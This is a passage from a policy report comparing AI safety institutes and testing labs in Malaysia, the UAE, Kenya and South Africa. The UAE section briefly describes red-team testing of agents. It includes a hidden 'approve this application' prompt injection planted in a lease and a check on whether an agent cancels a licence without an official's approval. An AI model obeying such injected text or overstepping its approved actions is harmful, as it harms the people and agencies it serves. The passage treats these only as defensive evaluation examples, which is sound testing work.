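The institute could use an existing government technical resource, MY-AI Standards, which the Digital Ministry launched in March 2026. AI Malaysia's *AI Governance & Policy* describes it as the national platform for AI standards. It gives organisations access to relevant standards and material to help apply them. Twentytwo13's *How Malaysia is building the 'trust infrastructure' for AI* places MY-AI Standards second in a four-layer model of governance, after ethics and before legislation and "adaptive regulation".

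A standard is an agreed description of how to do something or of what a product must achieve. For example, a standard might require a hospital to check an X-ray system's error rates before using it and after every update. The hospital would still need a test set, someone to run it and a view on what error rate is tolerable. MY-AISafe could supply these, which a library of standards cannot. It might publish a set of Malaysian X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and explain how to use it to meet the standard.

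The platform also makes assurance easier, because a buyer can compare reports from two auditors who work from the same standard. But consulting the platform does not show that an organisation follows anything on it, and some suppliers will be tempted to imply otherwise in their advertising.

Malaysia also has a 2026 memorandum with IBM. Such memoranda usually state an intention to cooperate but don't oblige either side to spend money or deliver anything, so this one adds nothing to the country's testing capacity until it leads to a tool, a training course or a test. IBM sells AI models as well as software for governing them, so if it helped MY-AISafe choose its methods, someone else would have to judge how IBM's own products performed under those methods.

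### The AI Governance Bill

Malaysia has no dedicated AI law. Its 2024 national guidelines set out seven voluntary principles for organisations, alongside existing laws such as those on data protection and cybersecurity. The AI Governance Bill would replace part of this voluntary system with legal duties. On 10 July 2026, NAIO published a consultation paper on the bill and gave the public three weeks to respond.

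The bill would apply to AI systems designed, developed, sold or used in Malaysia. It would also cover systems running on foreign servers if the organisation using them is established in Malaysia. Personal use would be exempt, as would systems used solely for defence or national security. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), a Malaysian law firm, explain that "developers" would include companies that adapt a model or build it into a larger system. A firm in Penang that turned an American model into a legal assistant would therefore have its own duties under the bill.

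Four kinds of harm form the baseline: death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty, and the breach of any written law. According to Baker McKenzie, another law firm, the bill would sort systems into three tiers of risk, each with its own rules. It would ban systems developed or deployed with intent to cause harm. Systems that create a risk of harm without such intent would be high-risk, and those responsible would have to assess and document the risks, keep the systems under human oversight and monitor them. Systems with no foreseeable material harm would face lighter duties.

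Testing would help with only part of this sorting, because no test can show intent. The same voice-cloning program might be illegal when used by a fraud ring and acceptable when used by an audiobook publisher. An evaluator can help distinguish high risk from low risk, since under the bill the risk level would depend on how likely, severe, widespread and lasting a harm would be, and whether it could be undone. Many disputes will probably be about that distinction. Because breaking *any* written law counts as harm, many ordinary products could end up in the high-risk tier for a possible breach of copyright or data protection, and their makers would want evidence that the risk is negligible.

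A new Central AI Authority would run the system and have three functions. Its safety function would maintain the risk framework, supervise assessments, support testing, set up incident reporting and cooperate with other countries on technical matters. Its investigation and enforcement function would determine what happened in an AI incident and issue directions to reduce the risk. Its "enablement" function would provide guidance, templates, training and sandboxes.

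A sandbox is a supervised trial under relaxed rules. For example, a lender might test a new credit model on a few hundred applications while the regulator monitored its error rates. Loan officers would still make every decision, so no customer would lose a loan because the model did badly. Baker McKenzie expects sandboxes to help smaller firms in particular, because they often lack the staff to deal with complex rules. The Authority could run one central sandbox or leave this to existing regulators with expertise in sectors such as finance or health. It could also delegate other powers to these "sectoral leads".

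Incident reports could be the most useful part of the bill for an institute deciding what to test. Developers and deployers would report failures and near misses, and the public could complain directly. If three clinics reported that the same chatbot had confused two medicines with similar names, the institute would have good reason to test every medical chatbot for that mistake. But the definition of an incident is very broad. It includes weaknesses and "unexpected effects" that might cause harm, which a busy chatbot could produce every day. Without a threshold for seriousness, the Authority might receive more reports than it could read.

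In November Gobind told parliament that one risk he wanted to monitor was children becoming emotionally dependent on AI companions. This does not fit easily under any of the four baseline harms, although the list is not exhaustive. He said the health ministry would handle the mental health aspects, and the ministry for women, family and community development would handle social protection.

The bill is late. In November 2025 the government was in the "final phase" of drafting it (The Star, *AI Governance Bill imminent*, 2025). Eight months later, in its consultation paper, the government was still asking the public how to define an AI system and what powers the sectoral leads should have. At the July launch it aimed to finish the bill by the end of 2026. In September Gobind expected to table it by the first quarter of 2027 (The Star, *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament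 by Q1 2027*, 2026), and by 5 October he expected to do so early that year (The Star, *Gobind*, 2026). Parliament would then have to debate and pass the bill, so MY-AISafe will probably operate without a supporting law for at least its first months.

### Inside the Authority or beside it

NAIO issued the consultation paper eighteen days before MY-AISafe launched. Neither law firm mentions the institute in its account of the proposals, though the institute's planned tasks overlap with those proposed in the paper.

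| Task | Proposed Central AI Authority | AI Malaysia and MY-AISafe |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Supports testing and supervises assessments | MY-AISafe tests and assesses safety risks |
| Methods and rules | Maintains the national risk framework | MY-AISafe develops evaluation methods and safety standards |
| Incidents | Collects reports, investigates, issues directions | No stated role |
| Help for organisations | Gives guidance and training, runs or oversees sandboxes | MY-AISafe gives technical advice; AI Malaysia promotes adoption and skills |
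| Work abroad | Cooperates on technical matters | AI Malaysia builds partnerships in ASEAN and beyond |

Parliament could make AI Malaysia the Authority, which would put MY-AISafe inside the regulator. There are some signs of this. One of NAIO's original tasks was to "regulate AI development". Bernama's *NAIO Set To Be Officially Institutionalised On July 28* (2026) reports that Gobind said in June 2026 that making the office permanent would give it authority to oversee and coordinate AI affairs. Alternatively, the law could create a new body and either transfer the institute to it or leave the institute in the company as an adviser. The paper's wording slightly favours the adviser role, because the Authority would "support" testing, which suggests that somebody else would do it. Gobind also presented the institute to parliament as separate from the legislation. This evidence is thin, and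 the government may not have decided.

The choice affects which systems the institute can examine. Britain's institute has to rely on developers' goodwill, but if MY-AISafe were part of the Authority, it could probably use the Authority's investigative powers to examine a system after an accident. These powers would be most useful against organisations in Malaysia. A hospital in Johor could hardly refuse a test of its chatbot, but an American developer could still decline to show Malaysian officials an unreleased model.

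Companies may be more open with an adviser that tests their systems but cannot punish them. In many countries, air accident investigators are separate from the authority that licenses airlines, so that pilots and engineers will speak freely. MY-AISafe could work in a similar way if the law let the Authority request tests and required it to respond to the findings, while the institute kept what firms told it voluntarily out of enforcement cases. Without a duty to respond, the Authority could ignore any finding it disliked.

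### Promoting AI and checking it

The objection to Malaysia's design is that one company has to speed up the use of AI and also find out what is wrong with it. AI Malaysia's *National AI Action Plan 2026* has 28 national initiatives and is meant to add 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points to economic growth each year and create 300,000 to 500,000 AI-related jobs. Malaysia is also supposed to reach the world's top ten for AI readiness by 2030. None of these headline targets measures safety, so a manager trying to meet them would have little reason to welcome a test that delayed a large project.

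The launch combined the two roles. Anwar presented a safety institute and offered three months of free premium AI tools to young people who complete a national AI course, with a target of 100,000 of them. The company's chair, Aireen Omar, has since said it will focus on moving quickly, executing with discipline and producing real economic and social results.

The government sees no contradiction. According to Astro Awani, AI Malaysia holds that governance and safety should make innovation easier, because businesses and public bodies will use AI more widely once they trust it. MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026) also gives building public trust as the institute's purpose. The first director of the American institute made a similar argument in 2024. There is also a practical argument, which the government has not stressed. Malaysia has few people who can test AI systems, and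 if they work in the company that coordinates AI projects, they can hear about a project early, when faults are still easy to correct.

The trust argument is a good one for most tests. If the institute finds that a tax chatbot misreads questions in Tamil, the people promoting the chatbot should want to know, and a fault found before launch does them little harm. Their interests diverge from the institute's when it finds that a project should stop, or that a system already in use has been treating people unfairly. The argument is weak in these cases, because the public has reason to trust an institute only if it would publish such findings.

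Public services are the most difficult case. The action plan calls for an "AI-augmented civil service", and AI Malaysia coordinates the plan across ministries. Unlike a bank customer who distrusts the bank's chatbot, someone who distrusts an immigration department's chatbot cannot go elsewhere. If MY-AISafe tested a government system that its parent company had promoted, even a correct favourable result would convince few sceptics.

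Critics had proposed different arrangements before the company existed. *Leading Regional AI Governance* (2025), by the Malaysian civil society group Sinar Project, called for an independent AI safety oversight body. The *AI Governance white paper* (2024), by the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, made separate recommendations for a policymaking body and a safety institute. Britain moved towards such a separation in the summer of 2026, when its business department took over AI adoption and its AI institute went to the Cabinet Office.

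Full separation might not achieve much in Malaysia, at least at first. A small independent institute would compete with AI Malaysia for engineers and would probably still answer to the Digital Ministry, which is also responsible for AI growth. The proposed Authority would mix roles too, but its "enablement" work is mostly training and guidance, which is easier to reconcile with enforcement than a growth target is. AI Malaysia should not become the Authority while keeping its growth targets, because it would then be enforcing the law against projects that count towards its own success.

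Simpler protections are possible within the company. MY-AISafe could have its own budget line, so that nobody could quietly move its money to an adoption programme, and its director could have the right to publish results without approval from the rest of the company. An outside team, perhaps from a university or another country's institute, could test the projects that AI Malaysia runs itself. The public AI registry proposed by Sinar Project would also help, because outsiders could see which government systems nobody had tested. AI Malaysia has not said whether it will adopt any of these measures. The board's charter and the bill are the obvious places to set them out.

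### A safety network for ASEAN

Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025 and used the year to promote the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI Safe. MyDIGITAL took charge of the proposal in October 2024, and the region's digital ministers endorsed it in Bangkok in January 2025. After a feasibility study and consultations with member states, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration to establish the network at their Kuala Lumpur summit in October 2025. The Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which MyDIGITAL hosts in partnership with the World Economic Forum, did much of the preparation.

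Khoo (2025), in *How Malaysia could take the lead in ASEAN AI Safe*, lists the network's aims as safety research, responsible adoption and common standards. She writes that Gobind promoted the safety of AI in deployment when he was in Bangkok. This is a sensible emphasis for a region that mostly uses models built elsewhere. It also distinguishes the ASEAN network from the international one, which concentrates on advanced AI and whose only ASEAN member is Singapore.

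The network was not yet operating when the leaders adopted the declaration. According to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025), the network will support ASEAN's senior digital officials and AI governance working group, build members' skills and encourage research "once formally operational". Malaysia plans to host a permanent secretariat. The announcement includes no opening date, staff numbers, budget or formula for sharing costs. Malaysia's 2025 budget set aside some money to prepare for the network, but this was national rather than regional funding. AI Malaysia's list of national milestones, which runs to July 2026, does not include the opening of a secretariat. The network is therefore still at the announced stage, like MY-AISafe.

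The case for the network rests partly on harms that cross borders. In *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia*, Yeoh and Tan argue that the region needs to cooperate against such risks while larger powers turn from safety to accelerating AI development. Yeoh works at the centre that prepared the network, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the point about borders is sound. A fraud ring that clones voices can call victims in Malaysia one week and in Thailand the next. If the Malaysian authorities shared samples of the fake voices, Thai banks could test their detectors on them before the calls reached Thailand.

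Cost is the other reason to share. Most of the expense of a good evaluation is in designing it, and adapting a finished one is much cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that a test of medical chatbots costs $500,000 to design and $50,000 to adapt to each country's language and clinics. Eleven countries would spend just over $6 million working separately, but about $1 million if they shared the design. The saving matters most to members such as Laos or Timor-Leste, which could hardly justify a laboratory of their own but could pay a few doctors and translators for a month.

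A shared body could also keep a pool of evaluators and lend them out. If Cambodia's health ministry wanted to check a product before buying it, the secretariat could send two evaluators to run a ready-made test and train local staff as they worked. The body could negotiate for the whole region as well. A developer might ignore one small country's request for technical help, but it would be harder to refuse eleven governments asking together. Southeast Asian institutes have already taken part in joint red-teaming, so some of the working relationships exist.

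Common standards would let members rely on each other's test results. A Vietnamese company could then show the same report to buyers in Hanoi and Manila. The report could cover problems such as data leaks, which do not depend much on language, while each country separately tested answers in its own language. Members would first have to agree on a method. The secretariat would also need to repeat some of the tests itself, because a weak national tester could undermine confidence in all the reports.

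The plan gives the network no power over companies or governments. ASEAN works by consensus, so a member that disliked a finding could probably keep it out of a joint publication. A regional office also cannot decide whether a Lao hospital should accept a chatbot that makes one dangerous mistake in a thousand answers. Each government would need at least one official who can read a test report, ask the secretariat hard questions about it and report the answers to a minister. Training these officials would be a cheap first project, and the secretariat could start before it had a laboratory.

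## United Arab Emirates: a national testing laboratory built with two firms

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a high-income country often classed as an emerging market. It belongs among these cases because private firms are partners in its testing laboratory and supply the testing tools. On 4 May 2026, at a conference in Abu Dhabi, the UAE Cyber Security Council launched the National AI Test and Validation Lab with Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, and Open Innovation AI, a UAE firm that sells software for running and securing AI systems. The Council, which is the national cybersecurity authority, writes the country's AI security policies and also governs the laboratory.

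The idea dates back to at least April 2025, when Open Innovation AI (2025) announced a partnership with the Council that included setting up security testing labs. By that November, the Council listed AI reliability testing among its services, along with tests of software, hardware and signals, according to Lokmat Times' *UAE announces approval of National Encryption Policy, issuance of executive regulation* (2025).

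### From submission to certificate

The laboratory tests models, the applications built on them, and agents, which can take actions such as sending a payment or changing a record with little or no human help. It is open to government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure, and firms in finance, health care, energy and telecommunications. The laboratory tests systems before deployment, according to Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience*, and UAE-based developers can have a product tested before they put it on the market.

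The partners list six areas of assessment in the launch statement (Open Innovation AI, 2026). The last column of the table gives an invented example for each, involving an agent that renews business licences for a ministry.

| Area | What the laboratory looks for | What a tester might do |
|---|---|---|
| Model security | Robustness and safety | Ask the same question in many wordings and compare the answers |
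| Threat defence | Prompt injection (hidden instructions) and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) | Hide the words "approve this application" in an uploaded lease |
| Data integrity | Leaks and privacy risks | Try to obtain another company's file |
| Supply-chain security | Tampering with the model or its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Check that the model file matches the developer's original |
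| Agent autonomy | Risks from the tools an agent can use | See whether the agent will cancel a licence without an official's approval |
| Regulatory compliance | Fit with UAE rules on AI, cloud services and cybersecurity | Check where the agent stores applicants' data |

A system that passes receives a national certification mark, which the partners intend as assurance that the system is secure. A buyer would learn much less from the mark about how well the system does its job, since a medical chatbot, for example, could resist every attack and still recommend the wrong dose. The list also omits fairness and whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. "Safety" in the first row might cover some of this, but the partners did not define it.

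The laboratory also aims to check systems against four international references, none of which sets a pass mark. ISO 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, so a company can comply with it and still release a weak chatbot. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes lists of common weaknesses in language-model applications and agents. The laboratory therefore has to decide how many of, say, 1,000 injection attempts may succeed before an agent fails the test. Five might be tolerable for an agent that only answers questions about opening hours, but one is probably too many for an agent that can move money.

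The value of the mark also depends on how long it lasts. Many agents rely on a model that another company hosts and updates, so an agent's behaviour can change even when its developer has changed nothing. The partners promise continuous red-teaming, which suggests they will retest certified systems. But the launch statement includes no expiry date, no rule on retesting after an update and no procedure for withdrawing a mark.

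### Who supplies what, and who owns it

Cisco supplies the networking, the computing equipment (with NVIDIA's GPUs) and AI Defense, its product for testing and protecting AI systems. Open Innovation AI supplies its Cluster Manager, which distributes work among the GPUs, and OI AI Security, a red-teaming product. A fourth participant, Emircom, is an Abu Dhabi provider of information and communications technology, according to Inc. Arabia's *UAE Cyber Security Council Unveils First National Lab To Certify AI Models*. The partners did not explain Emircom's role in the laboratory, though it may have installed the equipment. The Council contributes its policies and its authority. Presumably it also makes the final decision on certificates, but the launch statement does not specify who signs them.

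The testing software appears to remain the property of the two firms. Abed Benaichouche, the chief executive of Open Innovation AI, spoke of putting "our platform at the service of the UAE's national mission". The partners call the laboratory "sovereign", which is true in the sense that the equipment is in the UAE and a UAE authority is in charge. But if Cisco raised the price of AI Defense or withdrew it, the Council would have to pay more or replace a large part of its testing software.

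At the launch, the partners did not say who would own the test results or whether the two firms could learn from them. This matters because a thorough test of an agent leaves a record of every attack that worked. The developer needs that record to fix the agent, but a criminal could use it to break in, and a security company could use it to improve its products. The partners also did not give a budget or say whether the Council pays the firms or developers pay for their tests.

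### Voluntary so far

Use of the laboratory appears to be voluntary. The launch statement describes whom it will serve but mentions no obligation to submit systems. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence* sets minimum security requirements for adopting AI, including testing and validation, an inventory of AI systems and human oversight of critical decisions. The official summary of the policy mentions neither the laboratory nor its mark, so an organisation can probably meet the testing requirement in other ways. New legislation does not seem close, since *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, a guide by the law firm CMS, lists none as forthcoming.

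The Council's chairman, Mohamed Al-Kuwaiti, wants to ensure the security of "every AI model and every AI agent deployed in our economy". A voluntary scheme is poorly suited to that goal because developers who expect to fail will not volunteer.

The UAE Cyber Security Council already has a model for making certification compulsory. Its *National Cyber Security Accreditation Program* certifies organisations, such as government bodies and cybersecurity providers, rather than AI systems. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Rahman and Subramoney, 2026) says that the programme's introduction during 2026 will begin to restrict the use of unaccredited security providers for critical infrastructure. The Council could attach a similar condition to the AI mark, for example by allowing power companies to use only certified agents. Failing the test would then exclude a product from part of the market, which would give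 developers much more reason to ask how the test works.

Anyone can consult the four international references and the Council's full policy, but the partners announced no pass marks at the launch. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer who knew the exact attack prompts could block only those. Publishing the pass marks or the tools' false-alarm rate would carry much less risk.

The partners said in May that the laboratory was already operational and would grow over the following months to analyse tens of thousands of agents a year. Since then, they do not seem to have published any test results or the number of systems tested. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) reports that companies are not required to disclose their use of AI, which would make a public list of certified systems particularly useful. A bank's customer may not know that an agent handled a loan application,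 or whether the agent had passed a test.

The laboratory still counts as announced because it has no public budget, staff numbers or findings. It is probably further along than Malaysia's institute, because the testing tools exist and, according to the partners, are in use.

### The case for industrial tools

Benaichouche argues that securing AI "cannot be a one-time exercise", because models change, agents act on their own and new attacks appear every week. Benaichouche expects the laboratory to analyse "tens to hundreds of thousands" of agents a year.

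Demand on that scale is plausible. *Cybersecurity, oversight and skills key as UAE advances AI ambitions, say experts* (Alzaabi, 2026) describes the federal Agentic AI Project, which aims to expand the use of agents across government. Its shared platform, FedAI, lets federal bodies develop and run their own. In the private sector, Cisco research reported by the newspaper Aletihad found that 92% of UAE organisations plan to deploy agents. Cisco has an interest in a high figure, and some organisations may not carry out their plans, but even a fraction of them could produce thousands of agents.

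At 10,000 agents a year, the low end of the forecast, the laboratory would have to test about 40 every working day. If one person needed a week to attack each agent by hand, testing every agent once would take more than 200 full-time testers, and testing them twice a year would take more than 400. The British institute has tested a few dozen advanced models much more thoroughly, but its method could not cover all the agents in a country.

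Automation also helps after certification, because the laboratory could try a newly discovered attack on thousands of certified agents within days. Cisco's threat researchers continuously update its automated tests. A state laboratory starting from nothing would need years to build a comparable team.

However, small error rates matter more at high volume. Suppose that the laboratory tests 20,000 agents in a year, that one in ten has a serious flaw, and that the tools catch 90% of the flawed ones. The other 200 flawed agents would go into service with a government mark. Automated tools are also better at trying known attacks than at judging whether an agent should have a given power. Someone who knows the ministry's work should decide whether the licensing agent can cancel licences, for example. The laboratory could run automated tests on every agent and reserve human testers for those that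 could do the most damage, but the partners did not mention human testers at the launch.

The argument for using industrial tools is strong, but it does not by itself justify making the toolmakers partners. The Council could have licensed the same software and run it with its own staff.

### Vendors who help to run the test

The partners call the laboratory's assessments "independent". They may well be independent of the developer whose system is being tested, but not of companies that sell AI products.

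Cisco sells its automated tests together with "guardrails", filters that check an AI system's inputs and outputs while it runs. If the laboratory uses Cisco's software and finds that an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, the agent's developer will want a quick remedy, which Cisco also sells. Cisco's guardrails may also score better in its tests without anyone intending it, because the same researchers' idea of an attack shapes both products. A rival's filter that works on different principles could then do worse in the test than in real use.

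Cisco also gains when organisations deploy more AI. Cisco (2025) announced a partnership with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, to build AI infrastructure in the UAE. Aletihad reported Cisco research that found only 25% of UAE organisations had robust GPU capacity, a gap that Cisco's equipment could fill. According to CairoScene's *GBM Launches UAE’s First Cisco-NVIDIA AI Lab*, GBM has since launched a separate commercial laboratory, using Cisco and NVIDIA technology, where Gulf organisations can test and deploy AI. A company could therefore develop an agent on Cisco equipment, have Cisco's software test it for the national mark, and buy Cisco's guardrails if the agent failed.

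A company that sells guardrails benefits from a test that finds many faults, while one that sells infrastructure benefits from a test that most systems pass. But both benefit more when testers find faults that a product can fix than when they conclude that an agent should not go into service at all.

Open Innovation AI has a more direct conflict because it builds the kinds of system that the laboratory tests. Al Bayan's *إطلاق نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي متقدم للأمن السيبراني خلال «جيسيك»* (2026) reports that the company and the Council launched a jointly developed cybersecurity model in September 2026. The model analyses code and security flaws and helps experts investigate attacks. If it were submitted to the laboratory for certification, the governing authority and one of the two main suppliers would both be judging their own work. TradeArabia's *Open Innovation AI, TACTICAAI tie up to offer sovereign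 agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the company agreed to develop agents for defence, security and critical infrastructure with another firm. Rival developers may hesitate to submit an agent to a laboratory that runs on a competitor's platform, because a thorough test can reveal how the agent works.

There is no public evidence that either firm has skewed a test. Companies with the relevant expertise nearly always have something to sell, and other governments work with them too. Cisco has joined LASR, a British AI security laboratory, according to Cisco executive Adele Every, but its role there is in research. In Abu Dhabi, Cisco's software helps decide which products get a government mark, so the safeguards need to be stricter.

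Financial auditing is a precedent, since many countries restrict what else an auditor may sell to a company whose accounts it checks. A complete ban on selling guardrails to developers whose models the laboratory tests would probably cause Cisco to leave. Under a milder arrangement, Council staff would set the pass marks and sign every certificate, and an outside tester would test anything a partner had built, including the Council's own model.

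The Council could also use its own records to check the test for bias, by comparing the pass rates of agents that use Cisco's guardrails with those of similar agents that use a competitor's. If the first group passed far more often, it would mean either that Cisco's guardrails are better or that the test favours them. Testing a sample of both groups with a second tool, such as the British institute's Inspect with attacks that neither company wrote, would help show which explanation is right.

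## Kenya and South Africa: a seat in the international network and a donor-funded university hub

Kenya is the only African member of the international network, although it has no institute of its own. South Africa is not a member, but the University of Cape Town has an AI safety research hub funded by the Canadian and British governments. A national institute would normally combine government representation abroad, which Kenya has, with a domestic research team, which South Africa has.

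### How Kenya got its seat

In March 2024 President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology. No other African country had created such a post, according to the policy journal InterMedia. Six months later, the American government named Kenya an initial member of the network, although Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement on which the network was based.

The reasons for choosing Kenya are partly guesswork. Kenya and the United States were on good terms, and Ruto had made a state visit to Washington that May. The network also needed a member like Kenya, because a group of only rich countries would have had trouble sounding sincere about one of its stated aims. In its mission statement, quoted in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the network promises to spread the benefits of AI "amongst countries at all stages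 of development".

Each member was supposed to send experts from its AI safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). Mabonga reports in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* that Kenya sent Thigo. A special envoy's office is diplomatic rather than scientific, so the network seems to have applied its own description loosely.

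### An envoy's office without a laboratory

Kenya's contribution has been mainly diplomatic, although it also took part in the network's Kiswahili tests. In Apolitical's *Who gets to build AI*, Thigo said the Kenyan team helps other members understand what safety, security and inclusivity mean in Kenya. This can improve even tests the team doesn't run. For example, a fraud test written in London might be about stolen credit cards. In Kenya, where people often pay by mobile phone, it would be more useful to check whether a model will write a text message claiming that the sender transferred money by mistake and asking for it back.

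The network's technical leadership has come from outside Kenya. American, British and Singaporean experts led its first joint test in 2024. Kenya is among the members behind the guidance in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, but outsiders can learn little from a joint document about how much each member contributed.

In September 2026, Kenya's government was working on an AI safety declaration with Australia, the United Kingdom and other countries, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Protecting children was a particular concern, which Ruto had also discussed with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, at a summit in Nairobi. The British High Commissioner has separately highlighted Britain's partnership with Kenya on AI safety, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards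 AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*.

That September, Kenya also signed a joint declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI, research and applications. The signing came days after the company named Kenya in a report on threats (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). Like Malaysia's memorandum with IBM, the declaration will add to testing capacity only if it leads to something concrete, such as pre-deployment access or training for Kenyan evaluators.

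None of this amounts to an institute, and Kenya does not seem to have announced one. The summary of the Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025 2030* (2025) promises a robust governance framework, but its main aim is to make Kenya the preferred regional hub for AI research, model development and innovation. Two of the strategy's three pillars are digital infrastructure and data.

Tech Policy Press' *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms* calls Kenya's network membership an encouraging first step, but says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems, contribute benchmarks and do independent tests. It also credits Kenya with a regulatory sandbox at the Communications Authority that supervises new AI applications. But Kamau (2026), in *Kenya urged to pilot AI regulatory Sandbox*, reports that in April 2026 a 90-day AI sandbox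 was still only a recommendation from a meeting in Nairobi. The two accounts may concern different schemes. Either way, a sandbox needs evaluators, because a regulator who doesn't measure anything during a trial will mostly learn what the company chooses to report.

Kenya could fill this gap without building a laboratory if Thigo's office kept the seat and paid a university team to do the technical work, much as India plans to do with its cells. The International Science Council (2026) reports that Dedan Kimathi University of Technology, for example, has gone beyond applying AI and now researches new machine-learning methods. Funding is the difficulty, because most of the money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign governments and multinational companies. Microsoft, Google and IBM have research operations in the country. If one of them funded the team, the team would need protection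 from that company when testing its products.

### The Cape Town hub

The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation with a strong focus on Africa, launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025. In its first three years, the hub plans to conduct research, provide training and influence policy, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025). Its partners include Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, and Deep Learning Indaba, which brings together Africa's machine-learning community.

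Jonathan Shock, interim director of the university's AI Initiative, leads the hub with Rachel Adams, the Global Center's chief executive. Shock said at the launch that most safety work elsewhere had focused on existential risks, and that researchers had paid far less attention to AI's effects on peace and security in African societies, such as election disinformation, surveillance and the effects on jobs. The hub is therefore closer to the second wave of institutes than to the British institute, although it also plans technical work on making AI systems reliable and protecting them from attack.

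Its main project so far is about harm to women and girls. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes "learning circles" in which researchers and community organisations develop a classification of such harms and a register of cases. Suppose a women's shelter reports that a client's former partner has spread a fake intimate image of her. The register could record what kind of tool made the image, where it spread, and whether the police or the platform acted. From twenty similar cases, a tester could learn which tools to examine and what requests to try, and lawmakers could see where the victims had failed to get help.

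A register like this will miss many cases, because people can report an AI harm only if they know that AI was involved. In the Global Center's own national survey of 3,095 South Africans, about two-thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. A woman turned down for a loan by a bank's algorithm, for example, might blame the branch manager. The register will probably capture visible harms such as fake images better than hidden ones such as biased scoring, so it is not a sound basis for estimating which is more common.

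The annual report's account of the hub does not give the size of the grant or the number of staff. The Global Center had a team of thirteen for all its work, and the university adds its own researchers. The hub can still count as staffed and funded, because it has named leaders, a multi-year grant and work under way. That puts it ahead of the Indian and Malaysian institutes. But the hub's current project is social research rather than testing, and the account describes no completed evaluation of an AI system, so it has not reached the stage of publishing results.

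The hub may find it easier to start testing with help from abroad. The Global Center is a founding partner of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of fifteen organisations that launched in Delhi in February 2026. Thigo spoke at the launch. Two other members, Digital Futures Lab and Karya, are building India's benchmark for gender bias in farming advice. Researchers in Cape Town could adapt the benchmark's paired questions to isiZulu or Sesotho instead of designing a test from scratch.

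### What foreign money does to a centre

The hub's grant comes from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), through their joint programme, AI for Development. An IDRC representative said at the launch that the hub was one of thirteen such laboratories. Foreign governments decided to fund an AI safety centre there, though South Africa contributes indirectly because the University of Cape Town is a public university.

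The donors do not seem to have imposed their own safety agenda. Britain runs the world's best-known institute for testing frontier models, yet it is paying for a hub whose leader wants more attention to other problems. But donors can also influence research indirectly, because applicants know what they like to fund. At the launch, the British government's representative, Emily Middleton, mentioned gender-based violence involving technology, and gendered harm became the hub's first major project. The Global Center already worked on gender and AI, so a shared interest explains the choice at least as well as pressure.

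Donor funding may have a larger effect on what the hub leaves out. A grant for research, training and policy influence suits papers, courses and workshops better than a permanent testing service, which has to retest systems after every update and keep engineers available to help ministries. Foreign money also gives the hub no authority at home. If a South African welfare agency bought software to detect fraudulent claims, the hub could offer to test it, but officials could decline, and might be especially reluctant to give claimants' records to a project with foreign sponsors.

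On the other hand, a hub funded by South African ministries might hesitate to criticise the welfare agency, which donors in Ottawa and London have no reason to protect. Those donors might be less comfortable if the hub found serious faults in a product that their own aid programmes had promoted in Africa, so it would help if the grant guaranteed the researchers' right to publish. The Global Center also lists Google and Meta as research partners, so a conflict-of-interest rule is advisable before the hub tests either company's models.

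Whether the hub will last is a bigger problem than who controls it. Its initial programme runs until about September 2028, but at the launch Shock spoke of a network of African innovators that might exist in five years. The Global Center is particularly vulnerable because the hub's two donors also fund its flagship projects, an African observatory on responsible AI and a global index. If both withdrew, it would lose its three major projects at once.

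Aid budgets can change quickly. At the network's first meeting in November 2024, the United States promised $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID, for safe and responsible AI in partner countries. By July 2025 the Trump administration had closed USAID. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. The Cape Town hub still launched with British support seven months later, but a renewal in 2028 would have to come from the smaller budget.

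A funding interruption would damage a register of harms, which becomes more useful as cases accumulate and researchers can see which harms are spreading. If the grant ended, the staff would probably leave for other projects and the record would stop, leaving a gap even if a new donor appeared a year later. The university could reduce this risk by paying for two or three permanent posts itself and using grants for everything else. A contribution from the South African government would also help, provided it came with the same freedom to publish.

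### The African agenda and its five pillars

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for a larger African institution. Its twenty-five authors include both leaders of the Cape Town hub and a member of the IDRC, which funds the hub. They therefore have an interest in more support for African safety research, but their main finding was easy to check. In August 2025 no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office, although some had teams that respond to computer security incidents.

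They also found that only 26.8% of the states they measured had any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. In its summary of the paper, the Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) lists five countries with meaningful activity: Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, is not among them.

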